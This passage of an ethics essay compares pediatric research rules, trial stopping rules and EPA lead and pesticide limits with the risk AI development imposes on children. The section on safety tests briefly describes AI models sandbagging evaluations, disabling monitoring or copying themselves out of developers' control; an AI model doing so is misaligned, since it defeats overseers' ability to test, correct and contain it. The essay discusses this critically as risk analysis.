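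No update had appeared by January 2026. That month, in *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) described it as forthcoming and the original as still the only international ethics guidance specific to cluster trials. They had reviewed 160 trials in which groups switch to a new intervention at different times. Of the 135 that reported on patients' consent, 55 had not obtained it, and 13 of those gave no reason. An earlier survey of trials from 2014 to 2019, *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, found that the reasons researchers gave for not obtaining consent did not match the minimum criteria in international guidance. Researchers evidently do not always follow the guidance closely, at least when they report their results.

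### The same limit for adults and children

In ordinary research, an adult's consent raises the risk a study may impose on her. A healthy woman can volunteer for a trial in which doctors infect her with malaria, but her healthy six-year-old can't take part, even with her permission. If nobody can refuse the exposure, a committee can't approve more than minimal risk for the mother either, because she hasn't consented. Her limit may even be lower than a sick child's, since parents can permit a minor increase over minimal risk in some research on their child's condition.

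McRae and colleagues write that a study "cannot proceed ethically" if it poses more than minimal risk and researchers can't obtain consent. The main exception is emergency medicine, where researchers may sometimes enroll an unconscious patient in a riskier trial of a treatment that could save his life.

If the same rule held for AI, the risk would be over the limit for a forty-year-old engineer as well as for her daughter, so the daughter's age would add nothing to the case and nobody would need to ask what a parent may permit. The rule would also bear on whether anyone may impose the risk. A committee that waives consent decides that the exposure is justified without anyone's authorization, rather than authorizing it on the villagers' behalf, and it can do so only when the risk is minimal. These waivers are therefore no exception to premise 8, which forbids only grave risks that nobody has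 authorized.

Whether the rule holds for AI depends on the reason for it. McRae and colleagues argue that exposing people to more than minimal risk without consent uses them as a mere means. This reason doesn't apply to an AI company, which endangers children without using them. A second reason for a low limit is that people who can't refuse need some other protection against researchers who underestimate the danger. McRae and colleagues come close to this reason when they discuss the US condition about rights and welfare, where they treat minimal risk as grounds for believing that the subjects' interests are safe. This second reason does extend to AI, because a child needs protection from other people's mistakes whether or not those people are using her.

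### The plan to reopen half of Norway's schools

In 2020 the Norwegian Institute of Public Health proposed an experiment on almost every older schoolchild in the country. The government had closed all schools on March 12 to slow the spread of COVID-19, and about a month later it decided to reopen them for grades 1 to 4. Under the plan registered with ISRCTN as *School opening in Norway during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the institute would hold a draw, perhaps on television, to choose half of the schools in each municipality to reopen for grades 5 to 10. Students in those grades at the other schools would stay home for four more weeks.

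As their main outcome, the researchers planned to count positive tests among adults aged 25 to 65 who lived with the children, rather than measure the children's own health. They would also look at hospital admissions and deaths among grandparents. Pupils in the open schools would get their lessons but run a higher risk of infection, and for pupils in the closed schools it would be the other way around. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, the main benefit to the pupils overall was that the results might spare them unwarranted closures later in the pandemic. Unlike an AI company, these researchers needed the children, because they wanted to vary the children's schooling.

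The regional ethics committee had rejected the trial by early September, and the national committee rejected it too. LeBlanc, Williamson and colleagues (2024) report in *Individual consent in cluster randomised trials for non-pharmaceutical interventions* that the main objection was that closed schools might harm pupils, since researchers should not risk people's safety to advance knowledge. Norwegian law also required individual consent almost without exception, and no pupil could have opted in or out.

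Some Norwegian researchers and politicians argued that only a large experiment could reliably show whether closing schools works. Medical Xpress' *Randomised trials could help to return children safely to schools* (2021) reports that experts elsewhere similarly blamed the lack of rigorous evidence for the wide differences between countries' reopening policies. The argument is that closing all schools when nobody knows whether it works is also an experiment, but people learn little from it.

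LeBlanc and colleagues took no position on whether Norway should change its law, but they proposed adding a third condition for overriding consent to the two in the Ottawa Statement. Under this condition, the study must be highly likely to close an "epistemic gap". Such a gap exists when the available evidence makes an intervention promising enough to consider imposing on people who haven't agreed, but not promising enough to introduce without a trial. The study must also be good enough to settle the question.

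They thought the school trial would have failed this test. Scientists already knew that the virus spreads through the air indoors and that policy measures reduce people's contacts. Families would have known which group they were in, and those with children in open schools might have become more careful. Children from open and closed schools would still have met outside school, blurring the comparison. A new variant or a vaccine might also have made the results useless a few months later.

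This seems too hasty a reason to do without a trial. A minister who knows that closing schools reduces contact still doesn't know how many infections it prevents, or whether preventing them is worth the loss of a month of lessons, and the Institute was trying to measure the effect. But LeBlanc and colleagues have a stronger case for the condition itself, which makes overriding consent harder and doesn't loosen the limit on risk. They add that there is no objective definition of an acceptable risk, and they leave open whether committees should accept more risk in a future emergency.

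An AI company might say it has to release a model to find out how it behaves in the world. Under this third condition, the company would have to show that no existing evidence could answer the question and that the release was designed well enough to answer it. The company would still have to meet the limit on risk.

Norway has since decided to relax its consent rule. Under a provision that Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, approved in its 2024–25 session, a regional ethics committee may allow a study without consent if consent is difficult or impossible to obtain, the study is likely to be very useful to society, and it involves little or no risk or disadvantage for the participants. In May, the national research ethics committees, De nasjonale forskningsetiske komiteene (2026), still described the changes as not yet in effect. Lawmakers kept a strict limit on risk even as they loosened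 the consent rule, and the school trial might well fail the new test too, given what the national committee thought about the harm to pupils.

### Policies that impose larger risks

The Norwegian government closed the country's schools without asking each family, and it could have reopened them all in the same way. Either decision would have exposed children to the same dangers as one arm of the proposed trial. The waiver rules didn't prevent either decision, because they apply only to studies, and making policy doesn't normally count as one.

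The fact that no ethics committee could approve something therefore doesn't by itself show that nobody may do it. Governments build roads on which they know some children will die. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) mentions speed limits and taxes as matters that communities legitimately decide for their members.

It isn't always obvious whether something is a policy or a study. Goldstein and colleagues describe a dispute about trials of government health programs. One side argues that the government would run the program anyway, so an ethics committee should review only what the researchers do, such as collecting and analyzing data. The other side replies that letting researchers assign the program at random changes how the government runs it, and that the committee should protect participants no matter who is in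 charge. On either view, a program with no study attached doesn't need the committee's approval.

People accept larger risks from public policies, such as roads and school closures, than from research. This is partly because a policy is supposed to serve the same population it endangers, while a study produces knowledge that may only help somebody else. A defender of AI development could class it with these policies, and AI companies can make a similar claim if their products really will benefit the children exposed to the risk. But people also accept the risks of policy because the government has some authority to decide for the public and has to answer for the result. An AI company has no such authority of its own, and it doesn't gain any just because a government hasn't banned what it is doing. Failing to ban something is different from deciding, after weighing the danger to children,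 that the country should accept it.

The size of the risk also matters. Building a road adds a little to each child's chance of dying young. If the experts who worry about AI are even roughly right, developing it is more like going to war than like building a road. Many people think a government can decide to go to war on its citizens' behalf, but hardly anyone thinks a company can.

### When a danger becomes part of daily life

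All of this assumes that "minimal risk" means a low level of risk, but the standard is a comparison with daily life, which can become more dangerous. If every child already lives with some chance of an AI catastrophe, a company could argue that this chance is now an ordinary risk, and that a new model that adds no more than that poses only minimal risk.

A standard that treated the risk from AI as normal could allow so much danger that it protected almost no one. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years is 1 percent. Each child then has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying from it. For a healthy ten-year-old in a rich country, that is several times the chance of dying from all other causes combined.

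In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, the philosopher Ariella Binik argues that the risks of research should be compared with the everyday risks faced by children who are "not unduly burdened by their daily lives", meaning children who are faring well. She bases this on an account of which things are good for a child. She rejects the two usual comparisons, which are with healthy children, as the Institute of Medicine's committee chose, or with the children in the study.

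The healthy-child standard works well enough when a danger affects only some children, but it fails when the danger affects all of them. A violent neighborhood doesn't raise the permitted risk, because most healthy children live somewhere safer. But a healthy child in a safe suburb is as exposed to a runaway AI system as any other child, so a committee that looked only at how healthy children actually live would have to count that danger as normal.

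Binik's standard does better because it can count a burden as undue even if every child in the world carries it. But it may not be enough for AI, because a future catastrophe needn't spoil a child's life before it happens. A six-year-old who is healthy, has friends and is learning to read seems to be faring well, even if she has a one in ten chance of dying before she is twenty. Binik's standard excludes that danger only if being safe from it is itself part of faring well, which seems plausible but needs an argument.

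A simpler argument doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. Suppose it would be wrong for a company to expose one child to a 1 percent risk of death for its own purposes. If a risk became acceptable by being common, the company could make its conduct acceptable by exposing all the other children too. This is absurd, so anyone estimating the ordinary risks of a child's life has to leave out the risk being judged. For example, when many children breathed their parents' cigarette smoke at home, that didn't justify letting researchers fill a nursery with smoke.

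McRae and colleagues may already have something like this in mind. They describe the risks of daily life as those that people "assume", often without thinking, such as the risk of walking to the store for food. People who make that walk get something they want, and they could have stayed at home. The US definition is less helpful because it refers to the harm people ordinarily "encounter", and people can encounter dangers that others have forced on them.

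A company could also point to Punjab, where the spraying counted as minimal risk partly because health workers already sprayed houses all over Pakistan. But the insecticide had also been tested for safety and effectiveness, and the World Health Organization recommended it. If it had been poisoning people for years, its wide use would not have made it safe to study without consent.

When many people are creating the danger being judged, it is harder to keep that danger out of the baseline of ordinary risk. A company could agree that AI risk as a whole isn't normal and still claim that its next model adds very little to the risk its rivals have already created. If its rivals all made the same claim, no company would ever exceed the limit, while the total danger kept growing. An ethics committee wouldn't accept this argument from the team in Punjab. Spraying one more house made almost no difference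 to what the neighbors breathed, but the committee would have to judge the spraying of the whole area, because the residents couldn't avoid it. A child can't avoid the combined danger from all the AI companies, so that is the risk to compare with ordinary life.

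## One outcome for every child: no adults-first order and no stopping rule

A parent who enrolls a child in a drug trial relies on more than the limit on risk. Usually adults have already taken the drug, only a few children take it at a time, and researchers can stop the trial if those children get sick. Each of these safeguards works only if harm can reach some people before others, so none would help if an AI system killed everyone, because no one would be left to protect.

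### How a trial limits the damage

The rule that adults go first is older than the current US regulations. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977) recommended studying animals and adults first, then older children, and then infants, "where appropriate". The earlier studies show how dangerous a treatment is and whether the research is likely to be informative. Older children go before infants because they are less vulnerable, understand more and can describe what they feel. Donna Snyder, a former pediatric ethicist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds that people who can consent for themselves should generally enroll before children.

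The adults-first order has exceptions. Trials of nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, started with children because the disease is worse in them and they were the most likely to benefit. FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children*, accepts that adult data are not always necessary or possible to collect. But *Issues When Initiating a Pediatric Medicinal Product Development* suggests that when a treatment is less urgent and raises a safety concern, children may have to wait until many adults have used the product after its approval.

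Under the FDA guidance, researchers should also learn as much as they can from as few children as possible. Many trials also have a monitoring board of experts who review the results as they come in. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, although FDA regulations require one only in a narrow set of cases.

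A recent vaccine trial shows how these safeguards work together. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) puts about 3 million children under five in the hospital each year. In the 1960s, an experimental vaccine made the disease worse in some infants, and two toddlers died. Researchers were therefore cautious in testing two new mRNA vaccines. They started with mice and cotton rats, went on to adults and to children who had already had the virus, and then enrolled about 90 children between 8 months and 2 years old, according to FDA's *Considerations for Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Vaccine Safety in Pediatric Populations* (2024). The monitoring board reviewed a full RSV season of data before letting the trial move on to infants aged 5 to 7 months. Until then, nothing had suggested that the vaccines made the disease worse.

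In the first groups of younger infants, 40 got a low dose of one of the vaccines and 20 got a placebo. The researchers had agreed in advance to pause if two participants developed severe RSV disease in the lungs or lower airways. When two did in July 2024, the company immediately stopped enrollment and dosing. The monitoring board met the next day, and the FDA put the trial on hold the day after that. By November, 5 of the 40 vaccinated infants had been severely ill, compared with 1 of the 20 on placebo. One vaccinated infant needed a ventilator, but all six recovered.

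These numbers are weak evidence of harm. If the vaccines had made no difference, at least five of the six severe cases would have fallen in the vaccinated group by chance about a third of the time. But a trial can stop for harm without strong evidence. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* reports that the threshold for stopping a trial because of harm is usually lower than for stopping because a treatment works.

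The 40 infants had already received two doses before the pause, and more of them fell severely ill after it. The pause did spare them a third dose, and about 40 of the 120 infants planned for that age group never entered the trial. The small group and the pause rule revealed the problem, which testing older people first had not.

None of these safeguards can work against an event that kills everyone. Adults can't face the risk first, because the same event would kill the children. There is no small first group, and nobody would be left to review the results. A permanent loss of human control is similar even if nobody dies at first, because by definition people can't reverse it. But a smaller catastrophe could leave the rest of the world some time to respond. For example, a virus designed with AI might kill thousands of people in one city before it reached the next.

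Physicists faced this problem in 1945. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. They couldn't find out by exposing a few volunteers, so they had to rely on calculation. Three of them studied the question, and their report, dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead, found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The people who approved the test did not know, as scientists do now, that ignition was impossible.

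### The same risk, separate or shared

Suppose 200 children with cancer join a trial of a drug that gives each of them a 0.1 percent risk of death, independently of the others. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2. The chance that every child survives is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one death is about 18 percent.

Suppose that every child in the world faces a 0.1 percent risk of death. *How many children under 5 worldwide* (2024) calculates from United Nations data that about 2.4 billion people are under 18, and SceneNow's *Egypt’s Child Population Reaches 39.7 Million in Early 2025* gives the same figure for 2025. The expected number of deaths is 2.4 million, whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be within 10,000 of that, but if all children share one risk, there is a 99.9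 percent chance that none of them die and a 0.1 percent chance that all of them do.

| | Risk to each child | Expected deaths | Chance that no child dies | Chance that every child dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 200, independent risks | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | practically zero |
| All children, independent risks | 0.1% | 2.4 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| All children, one shared risk | 0.1% | 2.4 million | 99.9% | 0.1% |

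A society has good reasons to care which of the last two rows describes it. The deaths of 2.4 million children would be a disaster, but 999 in every 1,000 children would survive it. After extinction nobody would rebuild, and no more children would be born. In Häggström's calculation, a one-in-a-million risk to the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10 million billion people who might live on earth in the future, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers conservative, raises the total to 10 billion. But Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

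### Deciding for one child

A guardian who considers only her own child has no such reason to prefer one row to another, because the child's risk is 0.1 percent in all of them. She might even slightly prefer the shared risk, because if her child survives it, so do all the child's friends. If the risks are independent, a school with 500 pupils has a 39 percent chance of losing at least one, so a child who survives may well lose a friend.

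Philosophers disagree about whether a decision for many people should follow from what is best for each person individually. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) examines Johann Frick's argument that it should. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and an independent 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the first only 8. Frick would choose the second, even though about 1,000 children will probably die, because it gives every child better prospects.

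Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces someone else to choose where he shoots. Shooting at the one box made of ordinary glass would kill the hostage inside. Shooting at the other 25 would kill no one, because their glass is thicker, but the splinters would disfigure the hostages and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. On both Frick's view and Rüger's, the chooser should save the hostage in the weak box if everyone can see who it is. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so shooting at it is the better bet for each of them (about 9.6 against 9.5). Frick's view then requires letting that person die. Rüger can't see why hiding the victim's identity should make this right.

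If Rüger is right, imposing a risk on all children could be wrong even if every guardian could accept it for her own child. But his objection doesn't show that a shared risk is worse than separate ones. He prefers to judge a policy by the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. If the risks are independent, some children will almost certainly die and have a very strong complaint, whereas with one shared risk there is a 99.9 percent chance that no child will die. Extinction must be especially bad for some other reason, such as the loss of everyone at once.

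### When the estimate is wrong

A guardian can be indifferent between a trial and a shared catastrophe only if she trusts the 0.1 percent figure in both cases. In a trial, the option to stop early protects the child if the figure proves too low.

Suppose the cancer drug kills one child in ten. Without a stopping rule, about 20 of the 200 children would die. If the researchers treated one child at a time, waited for each result and stopped at the second death, only two would die. The average child's risk would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Real trials can't move that slowly, and as the RSV trial shows, harm can appear after several children have had their doses. The protection is also uneven, since the first child to take the drug can't benefit from earlier results. But the stopping rule makes most children in the trial considerably safer.

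A mother who is told that her son's risk is 0.1 percent in a trial and 0.1 percent from AI therefore has a reason to prefer the trial, even if she cares about nobody else's child. She could be indifferent if both figures already allowed for errors and for the chance to stop, but estimates of AI risk vary far too widely to support that assumption. The difference somewhat strengthens the claim that no proxy could authorize the AI risk, because a parent who permits a trial can withdraw her child and other people will keep checking the risk, while a parent who permitted catastrophic AI risk would have neither protection.

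Being able to stop matters even more when people face the same kind of risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2 percent. He meant the risk from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying the number to each new model, because if one company is allowed to take a 2 percent risk with one release, it may do so again with the next, and so may its competitors. If each release carries a separate 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving ten releases is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. It falls below half with the 35th release.

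This calculation assumes that each release adds a new 2 percent risk even if all the earlier ones went well. That may be too pessimistic, because the 2 percent may mostly reflect uncertainty about a single question, such as whether current training methods can produce a system that would seize control at all. In that case, the total risk could stay close to 2 percent however many releases there are, because if the methods can't produce such a system, no release will cause that catastrophe. But the assumption may be too optimistic, because newer models are more capable, and the safety of a weak model is poor evidence that a stronger one is safe.

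In the RSV trial, two severe cases were enough to end the dosing. A series of AI releases might give no comparable warning, because each release could look harmless until one killed everyone.

### Safety tests and staged releases

AI companies can reply that they have a kind of stopping rule. They test models before release and can give a new model to a few users first. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. OpenAI rated a model from low to critical in each area and used the highest rating to decide what it could do with the model.

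Such tests can reveal that a model can break into computers or help design a virus before anyone uses it for that, so the company can hold it back. A staged release can also expose problems that arise in many small, separate incidents, such as dangerous medical advice, just as a small trial can expose a drug's side effects. But limiting the number of users may not reduce the number of people in danger. If one of the first hundred users builds a weapon with the model, or if the model escapes from the company's computers, the girl in Nairobi is in danger even though almost nobody has access to it yet.

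Häggström argued in August 2025 that the tests would fail once models became powerful enough. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and people kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after their release. A capable model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, so the company can trust the results only if it already knows that the model won't deceive it. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 listed sandbagging among the abilities it was not yet testing for. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so some of the danger begins before there are any results.

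It follows from Häggström's argument that failing this kind of test is much better evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. But he goes too far in concluding that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless. Testers may still find a dangerous ability in a model that can't yet fool them, and the company can stop there.

Another difference is that nobody can check a test for extinction risk against the outcome it is supposed to predict and then improve the test. In the RSV vaccine trial, researchers could make that comparison. Animal studies of the vaccines had shown no sign of worse disease, and the trial showed what happened to a few dozen children. According to the FDA, the World Health Organization's guideline on these vaccines warns that researchers will learn how well animal tests predict harm only by vaccinating infants who have never had the virus.

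The experts in the 2026 Delphi study expected safeguards to help, but they still put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities above 10 percent with safeguards in place. Their estimate is an opinion about safeguards in general and doesn't measure what testing achieves. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, safeguards would leave a great deal of danger that nobody had caught in time.

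The companies' reply is more convincing if the stopping rule responds to warning signs. The RSV researchers paused after two severe illnesses because they knew from the 1960s that deaths might follow. AI developers could agree in advance to stop training if a model disabled its monitoring or copied itself to outside computers. That would lower a child's risk, provided that a warning came before the disaster and that somebody could enforce the pause. In the RSV trial, the FDA used its power to keep the company from resuming, and did so within two days. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the rules in its framework for itself. Häggström, who doubts that informed consent can work for projects on this scale, wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model, which could mean waiting until better tests exist.

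## When protecting children sets the limit for everyone

Researchers who think a drug is too dangerous for children can test it on adults alone. But the developer of an AI system that might escape human control can't expose only adults to that risk, because the danger reaches everyone. A limit on the risk to children therefore also limits the risk that adults can choose to take.

Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades, because children breathe the same air as adults and eat much of the same food. US limits on lead in the air and pesticides in food depend heavily on what harms children. But officials set these limits without requiring zero risk or asking parents' permission.

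### Lead in the air

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on lead and other common air pollutants, strict enough to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. When EPA first limited lead in 1978, no study had shown harm to children's thinking at blood lead levels below 50 micrograms per deciliter. To keep most children below 30, the agency limited lead in the air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter. Later studies found harm below 10 micrograms per deciliter of blood, and by 2008 EPA no longer recognized any level of lead in a child's blood as safe.

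Without a safe level to aim for, the agency worked backwards from children's IQ scores. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) estimates that each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air adds about 7 micrograms per deciliter to a child's blood. Four studies of children with fairly low blood levels found losses of between 1.56 and 2.94 IQ points for each microgram per deciliter, with a median of 1.75. So the average loss among children who breathe air at the limit is roughly

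IQ loss = lead in air × 7 × 1.75

At 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, the loss is about 1.8 points, and at 0.20 it is about 2.5. EPA had chosen a two-point loss as its benchmark, so it set the new limit at 0.15, a tenth of the old one.

The two-point benchmark was a policy judgment. EPA's scientific advisers considered a population-wide loss of even one or two points highly significant, and EPA wrote that ideally children would lose no IQ points to lead. But the Clean Air Act doesn't require zero risk, and the Supreme Court has read it to mean that a limit should be no stricter than necessary. EPA thought any limit below 0.15 would be too strict, even though a less favorable estimate of how much airborne lead reaches the blood put the loss under that limit at 2.6 points. The Supreme Court had also ruled that EPA could not consider the cost to industry.

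Battery recyclers and a lead company sued EPA over the limit. They argued that it was stricter than necessary to protect young American children as a whole, because EPA had based it on the most exposed children, mainly those living near sources of lead such as smelters. A federal appeals court upheld the limit. Rogers (2010), in *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, quoted an earlier ruling that if a pollutant harms sensitive people such as children, "EPA must strengthen the entire national standard".

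The companies also said that nobody could detect a two-point loss in an individual child, because IQ tests aren't that precise. Rogers replied that they had confused the risk to one person with the risk to a population. A small drop in the average can greatly change the share of people with very high or very low scores. In EPA's example, if the average IQ fell from 100 to 95, the share of people scoring above 130 would fall from 2.3 percent to about 1 percent.

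According to the Senate report on the Act, however, regulators should consider a representative sample of the sensitive group, so the limit doesn't have to protect the most fragile child in the country.

In 2016, EPA kept the limit at 0.15. EPA's *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards* still listed a further review as current in March 2026. The agency's fiscal year 2026 plans for lead, last updated in October, include amended rules for smelters that recycle lead but no change to the national limit.

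### Pesticides in food

In 1996, Congress rewrote the rules on pesticide residues in food with the Food Quality Protection Act. EPA sets a "tolerance," the most residue a food may contain, for each pesticide in each food. Federal law (*Requirement for tolerance or exemption*) requires EPA to find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the residue. EPA must also publish a separate finding for infants and children, who may eat unusually large amounts of certain foods and may be more sensitive to the residues.

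If a pesticide is harmless below a certain dose, EPA must normally add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. For example, if the usual calculations suggest that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight is safe, EPA has to keep children's exposure below 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. A grower can't know whether a child or an adult will eat a particular apple, so if children's exposure determines the legal limit on residue, the apples adults eat have to meet that limit too.

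The margin allows for the chance that a pesticide is more toxic before or soon after birth, and for gaps in the data on children. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for children. A manufacturer who wants a looser limit therefore can't rely on a lack of evidence of harm. EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, a summary by an environmental campaign group, contrasts this requirement with a rival industry-backed bill that would have encouraged protecting children without requiring it.

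A reasonable certainty of no harm is not a guarantee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the 1996 Act left other food additives under the older Delaney Clause, a "zero-risk" standard.

The Act lets EPA keep a tolerance that would otherwise be too loose if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if farmers need it to avoid a significant disruption to the food supply. This exception covers harms for which EPA can't identify a safe dose, as may be true of some cancers. The yearly risk may be up to ten times what the law would otherwise allow, and the lifetime risk up to twice. Congress thus accepted some added risk in return for these benefits, but it still required the residue to pass the separate safety test for infants and children.

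These protections for children were still in the U.S. Code in January 2026.

### The ban on exposing children in research

EPA allows traces of pesticide in the food children eat, but it does not let its scientists give children pesticides for research. EPA's *Protections for Subjects in Human Research* (2006) banned pesticide research that intentionally exposes children or pregnant women. The regulations provide that "under no circumstances" may the agency conduct or support research that intentionally exposes a child to a substance. EPA explains that the ban also covers pesticide studies that other organizations intend to submit to it.

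The ban has no exception for tiny doses or for studies that parents have permitted. That makes it stricter than Subpart D, which lets a parent permit a study that poses minimal risk. The ban was still in EPA's *Protection of Human Subjects* in September 2026.

The EPA defines an exposure as intentional if it "would not have occurred but for the human subject's participation in the study". Under separate rules, scientists may still observe children who would have been exposed anyway.

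That distinction can be hard to apply, as an earlier dispute over one of EPA's own studies showed. The Children's Environmental Exposure Research Study (CHEERS) would have followed about 60 young children in Florida for two years. Researchers planned to measure the children's contact with pesticides and other household chemicals in homes where parents already used pesticides. Families would have received up to $970, and the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, had agreed to pay part of the cost. Critics feared that parents would keep spraying to stay in the study. EPA canceled it in April 2005, after two senators threatened to block the confirmation of the agency's new head.

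If the families would have sprayed anyway, CHEERS would have added nothing to the children's exposure. But if the money had persuaded even one mother to keep spraying when she would otherwise have stopped, her child's exposure would have been intentional under the definition EPA adopted a year later. Canceling the study removed this danger, but not the pesticides families were already using.

### Why the agency can forbid one exposure and tolerate another

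The size of the danger can't explain the difference between EPA's rules. The research ban would apply even if a researcher gave a child less pesticide than the child would legally get from an apple.

A better explanation is that a researcher who doses a child is using her to learn something, whereas a farmer whose orchard spray reaches a child is not. The same distinction came up in a lawsuit over a Baltimore study in which researchers affiliated with Johns Hopkins University tested whether cheaper ways of dealing with lead paint reduced children's blood lead as much as more expensive ones. Parents sued, saying nobody had adequately told them about the study's aim and possible risks. According to *Societal and ethical issues in human biomonitoring*, the judge argued that the researchers had intentionally put children at risk and used them as "measurement tools". A smelter may expose nearby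 children to far more lead without using them in this way.

Avoiding all exposure is also much easier in research. EPA can eliminate the exposure from a study by not running it, and the only loss is the knowledge the study would have produced. To remove all lead from the air, EPA would have to shut down useful industries and deal with old lead that still blows around in dust.

EPA's role also differs, because it reduces a danger that other people create when it limits lead, but would create one itself if it dosed a child. Similarly, a doctor who gets a patient down from twenty cigarettes a day to two has helped him, but she should not give two a day to someone who doesn't smoke.

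These explanations make the two policies consistent, but they have different implications for an AI company. The company resembles the smelter in that it doesn't use the children it endangers, so the reason for an absolute ban doesn't apply. But the danger from a model that nobody has trained yet is more like the danger from a proposed study, since a government could avoid it entirely by refusing permission. The public would then lose the model's benefits, which might be far greater than the knowledge from one study. The company also can't use EPA's defense that it is only reducing a danger created by others, unless its work makes its competitors' systems safer.

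### From lead to AI

The environmental rules support part of the argument about AI. Under these rules, an exposure can be unacceptable even if most people can tolerate it, and under the pesticide law, gaps in the evidence are also a reason for caution. An AI company that followed the same approach couldn't treat the lack of any past AI catastrophe as proof that its next model is safe.

But these rules also show that a society can expose children to some danger without their parents' permission. A mother in a town with a smelter can't demand lead-free air for her daughter. EPA isn't allowed to consider costs when it limits lead in the air, but it does consider practicality elsewhere. In 2001, when it defined dangerous levels of lead in household paint, dust and soil, it avoided a standard that would call for removing all the lead. It feared that states would leave the program and property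 owners would ignore its advice, and it didn't want to waste resources on negligible risks.

Children can't vote out the officials who make these decisions. *An Exploration of Ethical Issues in Research in Children's Health* points out that children have no political voice independent of their parents' and suggests this may be why services for older Americans get much more money than those for families with children. A legal duty to protect children partly makes up for their lack of a political voice, because adults can go to court if officials neglect that duty.

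The tolerated harms are also much smaller than the one at issue with AI. Losing two IQ points is a real loss, but a government's authority to accept it for some children doesn't extend to accepting a 1 percent chance that all children die. The precedents refute a demand for zero risk but not premise 8, which says that nobody may impose a grave risk without authorization and doesn't apply to small risks.

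The idea that the most vulnerable people should set the limit also applies less clearly to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Lead does more harm to a young child's brain than to an adult's, so a limit based on children gives adults extra protection. But a toddler is no more physically sensitive than an adult to a catastrophe that kills everyone, although she would lose more years of life.

Unlike an adult, a child can't accept the risk. This difference matters only if adults actually do accept it. In cluster trials where nobody can refuse, the rules allow only minimal risk for adults too, so protecting children adds little further restriction.

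Suppose every adult in the world voted to accept a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer. If they understood the risk, they might authorize it for themselves, but not for the world's 2.4 billion children. They couldn't build the AI system without endangering those children, so the limit for children would still apply to the whole project. The child-centered argument therefore adds something to a general complaint about consent, because its conclusion would hold even if every adult agreed to the risk.

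Regulators would also find such a limit hard to enforce. EPA can check its lead standard by sampling the air, and it considers monitors near schools and playgrounds especially useful because children are more sensitive to lead. Regulators have no comparable way to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. They would have to regulate something they can observe, such as what a model can do in tests, and people would disagree about how much risk that leaves.

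### Do children get a veto?

An adult might object that this lets children's interests override his choices. Competent adults are allowed to climb dangerous mountains or volunteer for malaria trials. A seventy-year-old with incurable cancer might gladly accept a small chance of human extinction for a good chance of a cure, and he may not see why the interests of other people's children should limit that choice.

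The usual reply is that adults may take such risks only when no one else has to share them. The patient may take an untested drug that could kill him, but he may not put it in the town's water supply, even if that is the only way he can get it. A rule against this doesn't interfere with his authority over his own life, because that authority doesn't extend to the lives of his neighbors' children.

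Taken literally, this reply would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work puts other people's children at some risk. The lead standard suggests a more sensible version, in which adults may share small risks with children, up to a limit that takes the children's interests seriously, but may take larger risks only if they can keep those risks to themselves. The risk to children would then rule out the patient's gamble if the chance of extinction is above the limit.

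This reply doesn't answer the patient's second complaint. He may agree that he has no right to gamble with the six-year-old's life, but he will still die without the cure. This complaint concerns his welfare rather than his freedom, and the two environmental laws treat such losses differently. When EPA sets an air standard, it can't consider even the harm to people's health that compliance costs might cause. The pesticide law lets EPA consider some benefits to consumers if the children's safety test is still met.

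The pesticide law's approach seems better for AI, where adults could die without the benefits they give up. A limit for children so strict that a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe outweighed a cure for cancer would be hard to defend. But a limit that rose whenever adults had enough to gain would not protect children when they most need it.

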